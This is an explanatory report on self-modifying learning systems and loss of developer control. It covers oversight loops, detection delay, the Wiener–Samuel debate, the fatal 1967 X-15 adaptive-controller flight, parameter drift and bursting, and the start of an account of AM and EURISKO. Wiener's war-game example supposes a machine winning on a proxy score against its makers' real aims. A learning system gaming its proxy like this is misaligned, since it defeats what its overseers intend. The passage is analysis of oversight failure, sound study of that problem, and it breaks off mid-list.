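# How developers lost control of self-modifying learning systems while relying on oversight

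## Self-modifying systems and the ways developers expected to control them

As it runs, a self-modifying learning system changes the part of itself that determines its later behaviour. That part may be a few numbers in a flight controller, the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), a set of rules, or the program's code. Unlike ordinary software, such a system can change itself after it has been tested, so its developers depend on oversight. They watch and test the system, approve or correct its changes, and keep some means of stopping it. Engineers have worked this way since the late 1950s.

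These systems come in four kinds, according to what changes. In the simplest, the designers fix the form of a calculation and the system adjusts its parameters, the numbers in it, during operation. An adaptive controller, such as the one flown on the X-15 rocket aircraft, raises or lowers its own gains, the factors by which it multiplies an error to produce a correction. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a checkers program that worked on the same principle. He gave a computer the rules, a sense of direction, and a redundant and incomplete list of features that might matter, without telling it how much each one counted or whether it was good or bad. After 8 or 10 hours of machine play, the program could outplay the person who had written it.

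A program that edits its own rules or code has more freedom, because nobody lists in advance what may change. It can have a rule for changing rules, as did EURISKO, a discovery program from around 1980. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared such arrangements to Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of logical types (classes, classes of classes, and so on). He put the machine with a rigid policy at the bottom and the machine whose policy improves with learning above it. He saw no specific limit to how many levels engineers might add.

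In a population bred by a test, a computer makes many variants of a design or program, scores each one, discards the worst and copies the best with random changes. The population changes even if no single variant changes itself. The developers' goals shape it only through the test, which almost always produces a proxy score, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want.

The last kind is a model trained on signals that it, its users or other models produce. Examples include a chatbot that learns from its conversations, a recommender that learns from clicks on the items it selected, and a language model that learns from text another model wrote. A model that a company trains once on a fixed collection of data and then freezes does not meet the definition. It does if its outputs, or people's reactions to them, go into the next round of training. This creates a feedback loop, in which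 the system's output alters the data it later learns from. Real systems often mix the kinds. For example, an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps only the edits that raise a score is both a self-editing program and a bred one.

### The loop, and where people enter it

All of these systems repeat the same loop. The current version, *v*, acts and generates experience, *e*, such as games, sensor readings, test scores or conversations. (For a bred system, *v* is the whole population.) A change rule, *U*, then uses both to produce a candidate, *c = U(v, e)*. Some systems also have an acceptance test, a check that *c* must pass to become the next version. If *c* fails, the system keeps *v*.

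Wiener described a simple self-modifying system, a checkers machine that learns from its games. The machine scores each legal move by weighing factors such as pieces gained, mobility and command of the board, then plays the move with the highest score. From time to time it stops playing and reviews past games to look for the weights that best distinguish wins from losses. It then plays with the new weights, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working.

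The system is hard to oversee because *e* depends on *v*. A slightly odd version plays slightly odd games, and the next version learns from those. Developers can read every line of *U* and check the first version thoroughly and still be unable to predict what the hundredth version will be like, because they would also need the experience in between, most of which does not exist until the system has run.

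People can step into the loop at four points, one of which is reading the output. This works well for faults that show. The checkers machines Wiener knew were clumsy in the end game because they kept one strategy from start to finish, and anybody who played them could see the clumsiness. Reading the output is much less useful against parameter drift, a slow change in a system's internal values that does not yet show in its behavior, so even an attentive observer may have nothing to notice.

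Developers can also score the system on tasks they choose. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) points out that the usual score for a learned model, its accuracy on data held back from training, assumes that the model will be used in conditions resembling its training data, which is often untrue. Without a measure suited to the real setting, developers are less able to find flaws before release. A self-modifying system may also have changed by the time somebody acts on its score, so the score may no longer apply.

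Approving changes one at a time may be the strictest form of oversight for a program with a few dozen legible rules, but nobody can read and assess a change to a million weights. Developers therefore tend to automate the acceptance test and put it inside the loop, where it may run thousands of times unattended. They then use their own judgement only once, when they write the test, before they have seen what sort of changes it will be applied to.

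The last way for developers to intervene is to switch the system off. This halts the self-modification loop but does not undo what the loop has already done. To undo it, developers need a rollback, which means restoring an earlier version. They can do this only if someone saved the earlier versions and knows which was the last good one. If a system went wrong at version 40 and its developers noticed at version 90, restoring version 89 would not help. The time between a system going wrong and its developers noticing is called the detection delay, and it matters at least as much as the quality of the switch.

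Developers can still reasonably rely on oversight, and they can collect evidence that it works, for instance by planting faults and timing how long the people monitoring the system take to find them. They rely on it too much when they leave a hazard in place because they expect to notice and correct any trouble, without evidence that they can. Studies of people who supervise automated machinery give some reason to doubt that expectation.

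### Prediction, correction and stopping

People who say that developers "lost control" of a system may mean any of three losses, which have different remedies.

Loss of prediction means that developers cannot say beforehand what the system will do. This is often the purpose of a learning system. Samuel could not have predicted his program's moves in detail, or he would have played as well as it did. An unpredictable system can still be manageable if its behaviour stays within bounds and its developers can bring it back when it goes outside them.

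Loss of correction is more serious. The developers adjust a setting, give feedback, reject a change or retrain the system, but its behaviour still does not match what they intend, or it improves in one place and deviates in another. They may also fail to correct the system because they do not know that anything is wrong.

Developers have lost the ability to stop a system when they cannot halt it, or cannot halt it without causing harm they are unable to accept. The switch may be out of reach, copies may be running elsewhere, or something may depend on the system to keep working, such as an aircraft that cannot fly with its controller off.

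Developers who gave up predicting a system's behaviour usually did so knowingly, because they expected to correct whatever they had not foreseen and to shut the system down if correction failed. In this report, loss of control begins when correction fails. The means developers relied on no longer keep the system's behaviour within what they intend, even if they can still switch it off. Failure to correct a system and failure to shut it down are therefore separate findings, and each needs its own evidence.

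This notion of control is narrower than the one in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). They complain that writers on the subject seldom establish what control is before discussing its loss. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. They call whoever sets the goals the entity (a person, a firm, a society) and whatever the entity uses to reach them the system.

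On this account, control requires four things. The entity must be able to set goals and later reset them. Its system needs a working control loop that repeatedly senses the surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. It also needs requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with disturbances, including enough speed, reach and force. Finally, the goals of the parts must agree sufficiently with one another and with the goals of the whole. Control can fail through any of these. For example, sensing can be distorted, too coarse or based on indicators that lag behind events, and intervention can come at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

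Chin and colleagues contrast this with the more common practice of defining loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an AI system. They give the example of a farmer who has a fine harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. In their sense, he is not in control. Under the narrower definition used here, he has not lost control, because the harvest did what he intended. The definitions also differ when a team's learning system drifts from its purpose, resists correction for an afternoon, and is then switched off with no harm done. Under the narrower definition, the team lost control of the system. Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so they could say that the team lost control of a lower-level goal but kept control of the higher ones.

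Their definition is better for asking whether a society still gets what it wants. It also covers the choice of goals, which the narrower definition treats as already made. Its breadth is a drawback, though, for asking whether oversight worked. If failing to reach one's goals counts as losing control, a great many disappointments qualify, and we would learn nothing from most of them about watching and correcting a machine that changes itself. Their control loop is useful under either definition because it describes fairly well what an overseer does: reading and scoring are ways of sensing, approval is a decision, and stopping is an intervention. They also observe that loss of control in their sense requires nothing close to superintelligence and has long been possible. The narrower kind has long been possible too, and people were already arguing about it when the only such machines played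 board games.

### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a machine that learns as a child does and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine but still be able to predict its behavior to some extent. Teachers of children are in the same position, and Turing treated this as an ordinary part of teaching rather than a warning.

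Wiener did mean to warn. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and he gave his argument as a lecture in Chicago on December 27, 1959; *Science* printed it the following May. He began from an attitude he found in the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not gone into it, and that a machine must therefore stay open to human interference at any time. He thought people should reject this entirely. His reasons come to five premises:

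1. Machines can and do exceed some of the limits of their designers. Checkers programs beat the people who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction (a little longer than Samuel's own figure), using tactics nobody foresaw and weightings nobody chose.
2. The techniques that make this possible take away the designer's working understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions.
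3. People may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but nothing guarantees that they will do so before it has finished its task.
4. Correcting a machine takes information as well as power. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still fall over, because his body does not tell him what position he is in.
5. What people tell a machine to pursue is often an incomplete account of what they want.

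Wiener argued that people may therefore not know when to turn a machine off until it is too late. If they cannot interfere effectively once it has started, he wrote, they should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

The part about timing can be written as an inequality, though Wiener did not do so. Let *D* be the detection delay, *R* the time people need to decide and act, and *H* the time from the departure to irreversible harm. A switch protects people only if *D + R < H*. Wiener's driver fails this condition because his car is so fast that it hits the wall before he can respond to what he sees. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory runs it for maximum productivity and learns, bankrupt and surrounded by bottles he cannot sell, that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory was not especially fast, and its switch worked throughout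 those six months, but the owner learned of the problem too late. Wiener usually blamed the speed of machines, but he also remarked that the trouble arises between any two controllers on very different time scales, whichever is faster. The bottle factory suggests that late information is the more general cause.

His fifth premise makes this worse. Wiener imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well win on points in a war the country did not survive. The points are a proxy for what the country wanted, and there would be no second attempt to improve them.

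Samuel, whose checkers-learning program was Wiener's main example, replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960. In the lines collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". If a machine seems to intend something, the programmer either specified that intention in advance or supplied the rules for deriving it from one that was specified. Samuel held that the machine can do nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. To think otherwise, he concluded, is to believe in magic, or to believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as their machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over man's world.

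Samuel denied Wiener's first premise, that a machine can go beyond the people who made it. Wiener denied Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not gone in, and above all the inference that the machine therefore stays under its makers' authority. These denials are less directly opposed than they look, because "gone in" can mean two things. If it means that the output follows from the program and its data, Samuel was right, but this settles very little. The theorems of geometry follow from the axioms, and whoever wrote down the axioms did not thereby know the theorems. If it means that the programmer knew what would come out, Samuel's own checkers program is a counterexample, since he described the correct signs and weights of its parameters as unknown and gave the program a way of finding them.

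Samuel concedes a good deal by allowing for subsidiary intentions. An intention that follows by rule from the programmer's instructions may still be one the programmer never thought of and would not have approved. In these lines, Samuel also does not address the premises about time and information. A machine that only carries out the consequences of its instructions can do so before anyone has worked out what those consequences are. His reply is even weaker for systems that learn from their users, because some of their input comes from people who are not the programmers and may not share the programmers' aims.

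Samuel had the stronger case on one point. Wiener mixed his argument about timing with talk of clever slaves who dominate their masters and with Samuel Butler's prophecy of rule by machines, and a reader could fairly object that this credits machines with ambitions. The timing argument does not depend on such ambitions and applies even to a bottle factory. Wiener seems to have known that the fault lay with people. When an interviewer asked him, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people who do not realise what machines can and cannot do, a view Samuel could have shared.

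Samuel did not change his mind about the rest of Wiener's argument. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. Nearly two decades later, a mathematician asked him to comment on an older and calmer paper of Wiener's. Samuel (1981) responded that Wiener had an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears were largely unjustified, given how much the computer had contributed to human progress. He also credited the computer with a million-fold advantage in speed over the brain. Wiener had based his argument on this gap in time scales, but Samuel considered it a benefit. Samuel was judging what computers had done for people overall, so his conclusion could hold even if nobody had managed to correct particular learning systems in time.

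## Self-tuning controllers whose output hid what was changing

Adaptive controllers are the simplest self-modifying systems. Engineers use them when the machine they control, or the conditions around it, will change during operation. Engineers were already building one for the X-15 while Wiener and Samuel argued about checkers. The US Air Force awarded the contract in June 1959, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). That was six months before Wiener's lecture.

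An aircraft's tail surfaces push against air, so the same deflection turns the aircraft sharply in dense air and hardly at all in thin air. The X-15 was dropped from a B-52 bomber at 45,000 feet, could climb above 350,000 feet, and landed about 12 minutes later. The pressure of the airflow on its surfaces ranged from almost nothing to about 1,889 pounds per square foot. A designer can choose one fixed gain as a compromise, or tie the gain to measurements of speed and altitude, which takes good measurements and good knowledge of the aerodynamics. An adaptive controller finds its gain by trial during the flight, so it doesn't need those measurements or that knowledge.

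### How the MH-96 set its own gain

Honeywell built the controller, the MH-96, and it flew on only one of the three X-15s, the X-15-3. It had a separate gain for pitch (nose up or down), roll and yaw (nose left or right). In pitch and roll it worked like this:

1. The pilot moves the stick. A circuit converts the movement into the rate of rotation the aircraft ought to have, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
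2. A gyroscope measures the actual rate of rotation, and the controller takes the difference.
3. The controller multiplies this difference by the gain, and a servo moves the tail surfaces by the resulting amount.
4. A filter picks out any oscillation at the frequency where the servo's own loop would start to become unstable. Another circuit compares the size of that oscillation with a fixed reference.
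5. If the oscillation is smaller than the reference, a motor raises the gain. If it is larger, the motor lowers the gain.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the quantity that drives the gain as *y = |Gδ| − k*, where δ is the controller's output, *G* the filter and *k* the threshold. The gain falls when *y* is positive and rises when it is negative, so it should settle at what engineers call the critical gain, where the system is on the verge of oscillation. The designers wanted a high gain because it makes the aircraft follow the pilot's command closely whatever the air is like, but running at the critical gain left the controller with almost no margin of stability.

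The gain changer measured vibration in one narrow frequency band as a proxy for how close the loop was to instability. It did not measure the air or the aircraft's handling. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how the reading could be wrong in either direction. Turbulence, airframe vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some oscillation at the filter's frequency, and any of them could push the gain down when nothing was wrong with the loop. A large, slow signal drove the electronics to their limits, which removed the small, fast oscillation from the signal, so the gain rose past its critical value. The loop then became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the servos were moving as fast as they could. It then sustained itself, which engineers call a limit cycle.

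### A good record, and two flights with too much gain

For most of its life the MH-96 did very well. It flew 65 times from December 1961, and pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s, and higher where the air was thin. The difference was clearest during re-entry, when the MH-96 damped out most of the aircraft's swaying before the air pressure built up, while the fixed-gain system usually left some for the pilot to deal with. According to a pilot's assessment in an appendix to NASA's report, the controller inspired confidence and left time to cross-check the instruments, and even for "sightseeing".

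Thompson and Welsh found that pilots distrusted the system at first, came to like it, and in some cases learned to distrust it again after it had "bitten" them. One complaint was that the aircraft gave no warning as it lost speed and felt solid "right up to the point at which loss of control occurs". Thompson and Welsh blame this on rate command, in which the stick sets a rate of rotation, and not on the adaptive gain. A fixed-gain system with rate command would have had the same fault.

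NASA found that the adaptive gain was away from its critical value most of the time, and that pilots usually could not feel it. Parts could also fail without the pilot knowing, because the duplicate channel raised its gain to make up for the loss. In 65 flights the controller had two persistent failures, one of which a pilot noticed and reported as a slight trim error. Maintenance technicians found eight more component failures that had not affected performance. The designers had intended the system to compensate in this way, but it meant that pilots could not be relied on to notice trouble inside the controller.

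Excessive gain had shown up before the first flight. When engineers connected the MH-96 to a full-size mock-up of the X-15's controls, they found considerable lost motion in the linkage, meaning that the servo could move slightly without moving the surface. While the aircraft was quiet, the gain drifted above its critical value with no effect until a disturbance took up the slack and the controls shook. The engineers slowed the servos and made the gain fall faster, so that the shaking stopped before the pilot could notice it. The repair was sensible, but it removed one of the few ways a pilot could have known that the gain had been too high.

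The hazard remained, and on two flights the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. According to NASA's record, one of these episodes began with a rather modest pitch command and some roll. The pitch gain was already at its maximum, far above the critical level, so even small commands could saturate the electronics. The servo reached its maximum speed, and the pitch oscillation used all the available tail movement. None was left for roll control, because the X-15 used the same pair of tail surfaces for both pitch and roll.

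### The flight of 15 November 1967

On the 65th flight, Major Michael J. Adams of the US Air Force reached about 266,000 feet with a full schedule of experiments. One of them, a moving probe in a pod on the right wingtip, was operating at high altitude for the first time. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a later NASA review by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | On the aircraft | Ground control |
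|---|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | Launch, with all systems normal | |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, arcing in the probe's motor disturbs the electrical system | All telemetry turns erratic. Altitude and speed disagree with radar. Six seconds later: "Okay, right on track" |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights | The flight controller acknowledges |
| 10:31:40 | He rocks the wings as planned but banks too far, and a slow yaw to the right begins | One controller reports a control problem, having seen unusually large servo movements |
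| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers | Fifteen seconds later: "You are looking real good" |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to the left-hand stick, which fires the control rockets directly | At 10:33:25: "A little bit high, Mike, but real good shape" |
| 10:33:39 | He says the aircraft seems "squirrelly" | |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin | Two seconds later the controller asks about the experiment and the camera |
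| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive | |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at full speed | |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up | |

The table leaves out what the controller's gains were doing, which neither Adams nor the flight controller seems to have known. Thompson and Welsh report that the arcing put noise into the filter's band, so the gain changer kept driving the gains down. In the lower atmosphere this would hardly have mattered, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But above the useful atmosphere the X-15 steered with small rockets. To save their fuel, the MH-96 armed them automatically when the average gain rose above 90 per cent of its maximum, which normally meant thin air, and disarmed them when it fell below 60 per cent. On this flight the noise held the gain down even in thin air, so the rockets stayed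 disarmed for almost the whole of the arc above the atmosphere.

Engineers had met a version of this fault on the simulator, where a sharp movement of the stick could lower the gain enough to disarm the rockets. They added a filter for stick movements and made the arming logic more tolerant of dips in gain, and NASA's report describes that problem as eliminated. These changes dealt with one source of false readings, but low gain could still disarm the rockets, and electrical noise got in by another route.

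Adams had little chance of noticing that the rockets were disarmed. No instrument showed it, and when they first disarmed, the tail surfaces still worked well, so he would not have felt the loss. Later, each time the schedule called for a manoeuvre, the rockets happened to have just rearmed and the aircraft responded. A pilot who tested the rockets by using them would have concluded each time that they were working.

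Shortly after the top of the climb he apparently realised something was wrong and changed to the left-hand stick. He then seems to have misread his main attitude display, which had a normal mode and a precision mode. Barshi and colleagues think he responded to the precision mode as if it were the normal one. His corrections turned the nose further from the direction of flight. At about 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and it went into a spin.

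During the spin the gain error reversed. Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation swamped the small oscillation that should have lowered the gains, and all of them rose to maximum. About ten seconds in, the high yaw rate falsely triggered a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope, which cut off the yaw damping, again without any indication to the pilot. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into thicker air with its pitch gain far too high. The pitch loop went into a limit cycle, swinging the tail surfaces through 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second, as fast as they could move, and Adams lost effective control of both pitch and roll. The forces on the airframe broke it up at around 60,000 feet, killing Adams.

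The developers' means of correcting the controller failed, but the pilot could still have stopped its self-adjustment by lowering the gain by hand or disengaging the MH-96. The procedure required him to disengage it when he changed sticks, and Barshi and colleagues think that doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. To stop the self-adjustment, he had to recognise, in a tumbling aircraft, a fault that no instrument displayed, and he had 17 seconds once the oscillation began.

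### How much of the blame belongs to the controller

Investigators and engineers who have studied the flight agree on most of the sequence of events but differ on its lessons. In 2008 Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the X-15 and the MH-96 in a computer simulation. They did not have the recorded flight data, so they worked from the conversation between pilot and ground. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft's heading drifted to about 15 degrees and held there. Near the peak of its flight the aircraft departed from its path and went into a spinning dive, with the adaptive gain oscillating in a limit cycle. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of stability and applied the same fault. This time the simulated aircraft completed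 its flight. They concluded that with such a controller all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely.

That claim is too strong. The 80 per cent loss is an assumption, and the paper says only that the electrical disturbance "could have" caused it. In Thompson and Welsh's account, the noise acted on the gains and, through them, on the control rockets. The simulation includes the engine, two tail surfaces and a rudder but no control rockets, so it cannot show the failure that let the heading drift at high altitude. It also failed to reproduce the excessive wing-rocking and Adams's recovery from the spin. The new controller had an advantage too, because its designers had built it to cope with this type of fault, a loss of effectiveness in a control surface. The simulation does show that the MH-96 could fail under a fault of that size and that a better design could survive it.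 A later version, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), more cautiously describes how events "might have led" to the crash.

In NASA's later review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) set out to examine the people and the machinery together. They call the accident the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data to trace failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft.

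Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to management. Nobody had required environmental tests of experimental equipment before it went on the aircraft if it was not critical to flight. The probe fell into that category, but its electrical noise reached flight-critical systems. The more immediate cause, they write, was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted the pilot when signs of malfunction appeared. They judge that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at that stage. The control room also lacked information. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts that the accident board recommended giving it a telemetered heading indicator, and that NASA installed an attitude display there after the crash.

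The board also recommended screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments, and they emphasize his extremely heavy workload instead. The controller's good record would not have encouraged anyone to suspect it.

The MH-96 still contributed to the accident. Barshi and colleagues write that it was known to oscillate near maximum gain, and they attribute the destruction of the aircraft to that oscillation. Engineers had therefore left a known hazard in place and relied on the pilot to correct it, without giving him the information he needed to do so. Thompson and Welsh, writing soon after the accident, reached what still seems the fairest verdict. They did not blame the adaptive concept alone, because separate surfaces for pitch and roll, faster actuators or an all-electric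 stick would each have prevented the final oscillation, but they did not absolve it either. An adaptive system was supposed to cope with the compromises of a real aircraft, and this one worked as designed in conditions its designers had not considered.

### The MIT rule and bursting

The X-15-3's gains went wrong within minutes because of an outside disturbance. Other adaptive controllers have failed after long periods of apparently perfect operation. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews several such cases, in which the first sign was usually unexpected instability.

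An early one concerns the MIT rule, a recipe for adjusting a controller's setting, θ, so that a machine behaves like a reference model chosen by the designer. Control engineers call the machine the plant. Let *e* be the difference between the plant's output and the model's. The rule is

*dθ/dt = −γ e (∂e/∂θ)*,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. In words, the rule moves the setting in whichever direction makes the squared error smaller, like somebody walking downhill in fog. The trouble is that the slope, ∂e/∂θ, depends on the plant, which the designer does not fully know. Designers therefore use the reference model to estimate it. Suppose that the setting is a single gain in front of the plant, that the input is a sine wave and that adaptation is slow. If the plant's output keeps roughly in step with the model's, the estimated slope has the right sign on average and the gain settles.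 If the plant lags the model by more than a quarter of a cycle, the sign is wrong on average and the rule drives the gain away from the value it should have. The same controller can therefore work with one input and fail with a faster one, which is why engineers found its failures so hard to predict.

Bursting is harder to detect. A controller may run for perhaps a week with its output where it should be, then oscillate violently for no visible reason. Anderson's example shows how this happens, and the algebra is short. The plant is

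*y′ + cy = bu*,

where *y* is the output, *y′* its rate of change, *u* the control signal, *b* the strength with which the control acts and *c* the rate at which the output dies away by itself. The designers want *y* to approach a target, *r*, at a rate *d*. If they knew *b* and *c*, they could set *u = [dr − (d − c)y]/b*. They do not know them, so the controller estimates both from the data as it runs, and uses the estimates *b̂* and *ĉ* in their place.

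Now suppose the target stays constant for a long time. The output settles, *y′* is zero, and the plant's equation reduces to *cy = bu*. From then on, the data determine only the ratio of *b* to *c*. If the true values are 1 and 1, those estimates fit the data perfectly, but so do 0.2 and 0.2, or −0.2 and −0.2. The prediction error is zero for all of them, so nothing holds the estimates in place. Small amounts of noise can then cause parameter drift, moving the estimates along this line of equally good answers for as long as the target stays constant.

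Substituting the estimates into the control law, with their ratio correct, gives

*y′ = −(bd/b̂)(y − r)*.

Any deviation from the target therefore changes exponentially, as *e^(pt)*, where *p = −bd/b̂* is the closed-loop pole. The deviation decays to zero if *p* is negative and grows if *p* is positive. This example uses *b = c = 1* and *d = 3*.

| *b̂* and *ĉ* | Pole | What happens to a small deviation |
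|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −3 | It dies away at the intended rate |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | −15 | It dies away five times as fast as intended |
| −0.2 and −0.2 | +15 | It grows |

In all three rows, an output exactly on target stays there, because *y − r* and *y′* are both zero. Someone watching the output sees a flat line while the controller goes from well tuned to overactive. The overactive controller may even look like an improvement, because it removes small deviations more quickly. With the pole at +15, a deviation of one part in a million grows to full size in less than one unit of time. A real controller would probably fail before the estimates changed sign, because the control signal becomes enormous as *b̂* shrinks towards zero, and the plant has delays and limits that the equation leaves out.

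The burst can then end on its own. A violently oscillating output carries enough information to estimate *b* and *c* separately again, so the estimates return to sensible values and the output settles. The drift then starts again. Operators who find the controller working normally the next morning may blame an outside disturbance.

Engineers have two main remedies. The first is persistent excitation, which means keeping the input varied enough for the data to keep determining every number the controller estimates. In Anderson's example, adding a steady sine wave to the target would be enough, because the size and timing of the plant's response would determine the two unknowns. But developers must then permanently disturb an output they want to hold still. The second remedy is to switch adaptation off when the signals carry too little information, and keep the last good settings. This stops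 the drift, but the controller no longer follows real changes in the plant, and somebody has to decide when to turn adaptation on again. Both remedies require developers to monitor how informative the input is and how the estimates are changing.

### Whether any adaptive algorithm could be trusted

By around 1980 theorists had proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable. Rohrs (1982), in *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, attacked the assumptions behind the proofs. They required the designer to know the plant's complexity, measured by the number of poles and zeros in its equations. Rohrs objected that no real plant meets this condition, because the model always omits small delays and fast vibrations. There is also always some disturbance at the output that nobody can measure.

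Rohrs found that every algorithm he examined contained what he called an infinite-gain operator, a part of the system in which a small input can produce an unlimited output. Roughly, an adaptive controller obtains its settings by multiplying an error by another signal and adding up the products over time. If the error persists and keeps in step with the other signal, the sum grows without limit, however small the error is. The growing settings raise the gain of the control loop, the high gain excites vibrations that the model left out, and the system becomes unstable. Sine waves in the target could cause this at particular frequencies. Disturbances at the output could cause it at any frequency, and so could a constant disturbance. In one of Rohrs's simulations, the system became unstable with a constant target of 0.3 and a disturbance with an amplitude of less than six millionths.

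Rohrs considered three large families of algorithms and concluded that nobody could use any of them with confidence in a practical design, "because instability will set in with a high probability". He argued that the infinite-gain operator was probably common to all adaptive control.

Anderson concedes much of this. He wrote his review to explain why practitioners' distrust of adaptive control is warranted. But he describes Rohrs's counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive algorithms, and puts it among failures that engineers can explain and avoid. His account of bursting provides one objection to the counterexample. A constant target with a tiny disturbance is exactly the situation in which estimates drift, because the data contain almost no information about the plant. Instability under those conditions is a reason to supply excitation or suspend adaptation, but it does not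 show that an algorithm would fail with an informative input.

Anderson's other objection is that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A simple model may describe a plant well while the controller acts gently, but badly once the controller acts fast enough to excite vibrations that the model omits. An adaptive algorithm can therefore recommend settings that are right for its model but destabilise the plant. On this view, the designer should limit how far the controller's settings may change before it has gathered new data, and should not expect a model fitted to fast signals to predict slow behaviour, or the reverse.

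Rohrs was right about the algorithms as their designers had published them. The proofs assumed away delays and disturbances that every real plant has, so a developer who relied on the proofs alone would have had no warning. His "high probability" is harder to accept for adaptive control in general, because it depends on what signals the system receives and whether anybody limits the adaptation. Anderson's remedies, however, require developers to know more in advance. They have to choose an excitation that is informative and stays within the frequency range where their model is accurate, and they cannot find that range by watching a steady output.

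## Programs that rewrite their own rules: AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wanted a program that could change far more of itself than the X-15's controller could. His program EURISKO used heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try next, and could apply them to one another, write new ones and delete old ones. Most of what people know about it comes from Lenat's paper *EURISKO* (1983), which describes its successes and candidly reports several times it went wrong.

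### AM, and why Lenat let the rules change

EURISKO grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM made new concepts by editing the code of old ones. Each concept had a short test, written in the programming language Lisp, for deciding whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that the thing was a set and that each of its members was a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout and get the test for a similar but more general concept. It started from set theory and, guided by 243 heuristics, reached numbers, multiplication and primes through such edits. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

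*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a profile based partly on interviews with Lenat, reports that after about 200 discoveries the share of AM's concepts that were good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. AM was defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. It had moved on to number theory with heuristics suited to sets, and it could not revise them.

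Lenat therefore decided in 1976 that his next program should treat heuristics as one more subject to explore. He expected this to be straightforward, but six years later he wrote that he had only just had some success.

### Units, slots and worth

Lenat stored EURISKO's knowledge in units. A unit is a record about one thing, such as a weapon, a mathematical operation, a user or a heuristic, with slots that each hold one kind of information. The unit for an energy gun in a space-war game had slots for the classes the gun belonged to, its attack tables and the person who had typed in the record. It also had two scores between 0 and 1000. "Worth" measured how useful the gun was on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns. "MyWorth" measured how useful the record was to EURISKO, and it fell from 500 to 400 after the program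 spent time comparing the gun with other weapons without useful results.

A heuristic's worth was a proxy score for how well it led to good discoveries. Other things being equal, EURISKO ran the heuristic with the higher worth.

The program worked in a loop:

1. It chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for anything from minutes to (rarely) days. Each topic had its own agenda, a list of tasks ranked by priority.
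2. It took the top task and checked whether the reasons for doing it still held. If the task's rating dropped below that of the next one, EURISKO put it back and looked again.
3. It collected the heuristics that might help and ran those that applied until it had used up the time or memory allowed. A heuristic could create units, change slots or add tasks.
4. It reviewed the result. It recorded how many heuristics had succeeded and what they had cost, and decided whether the task should go back on the agenda. A failed task usually went back together with new tasks that might make it succeed next time.

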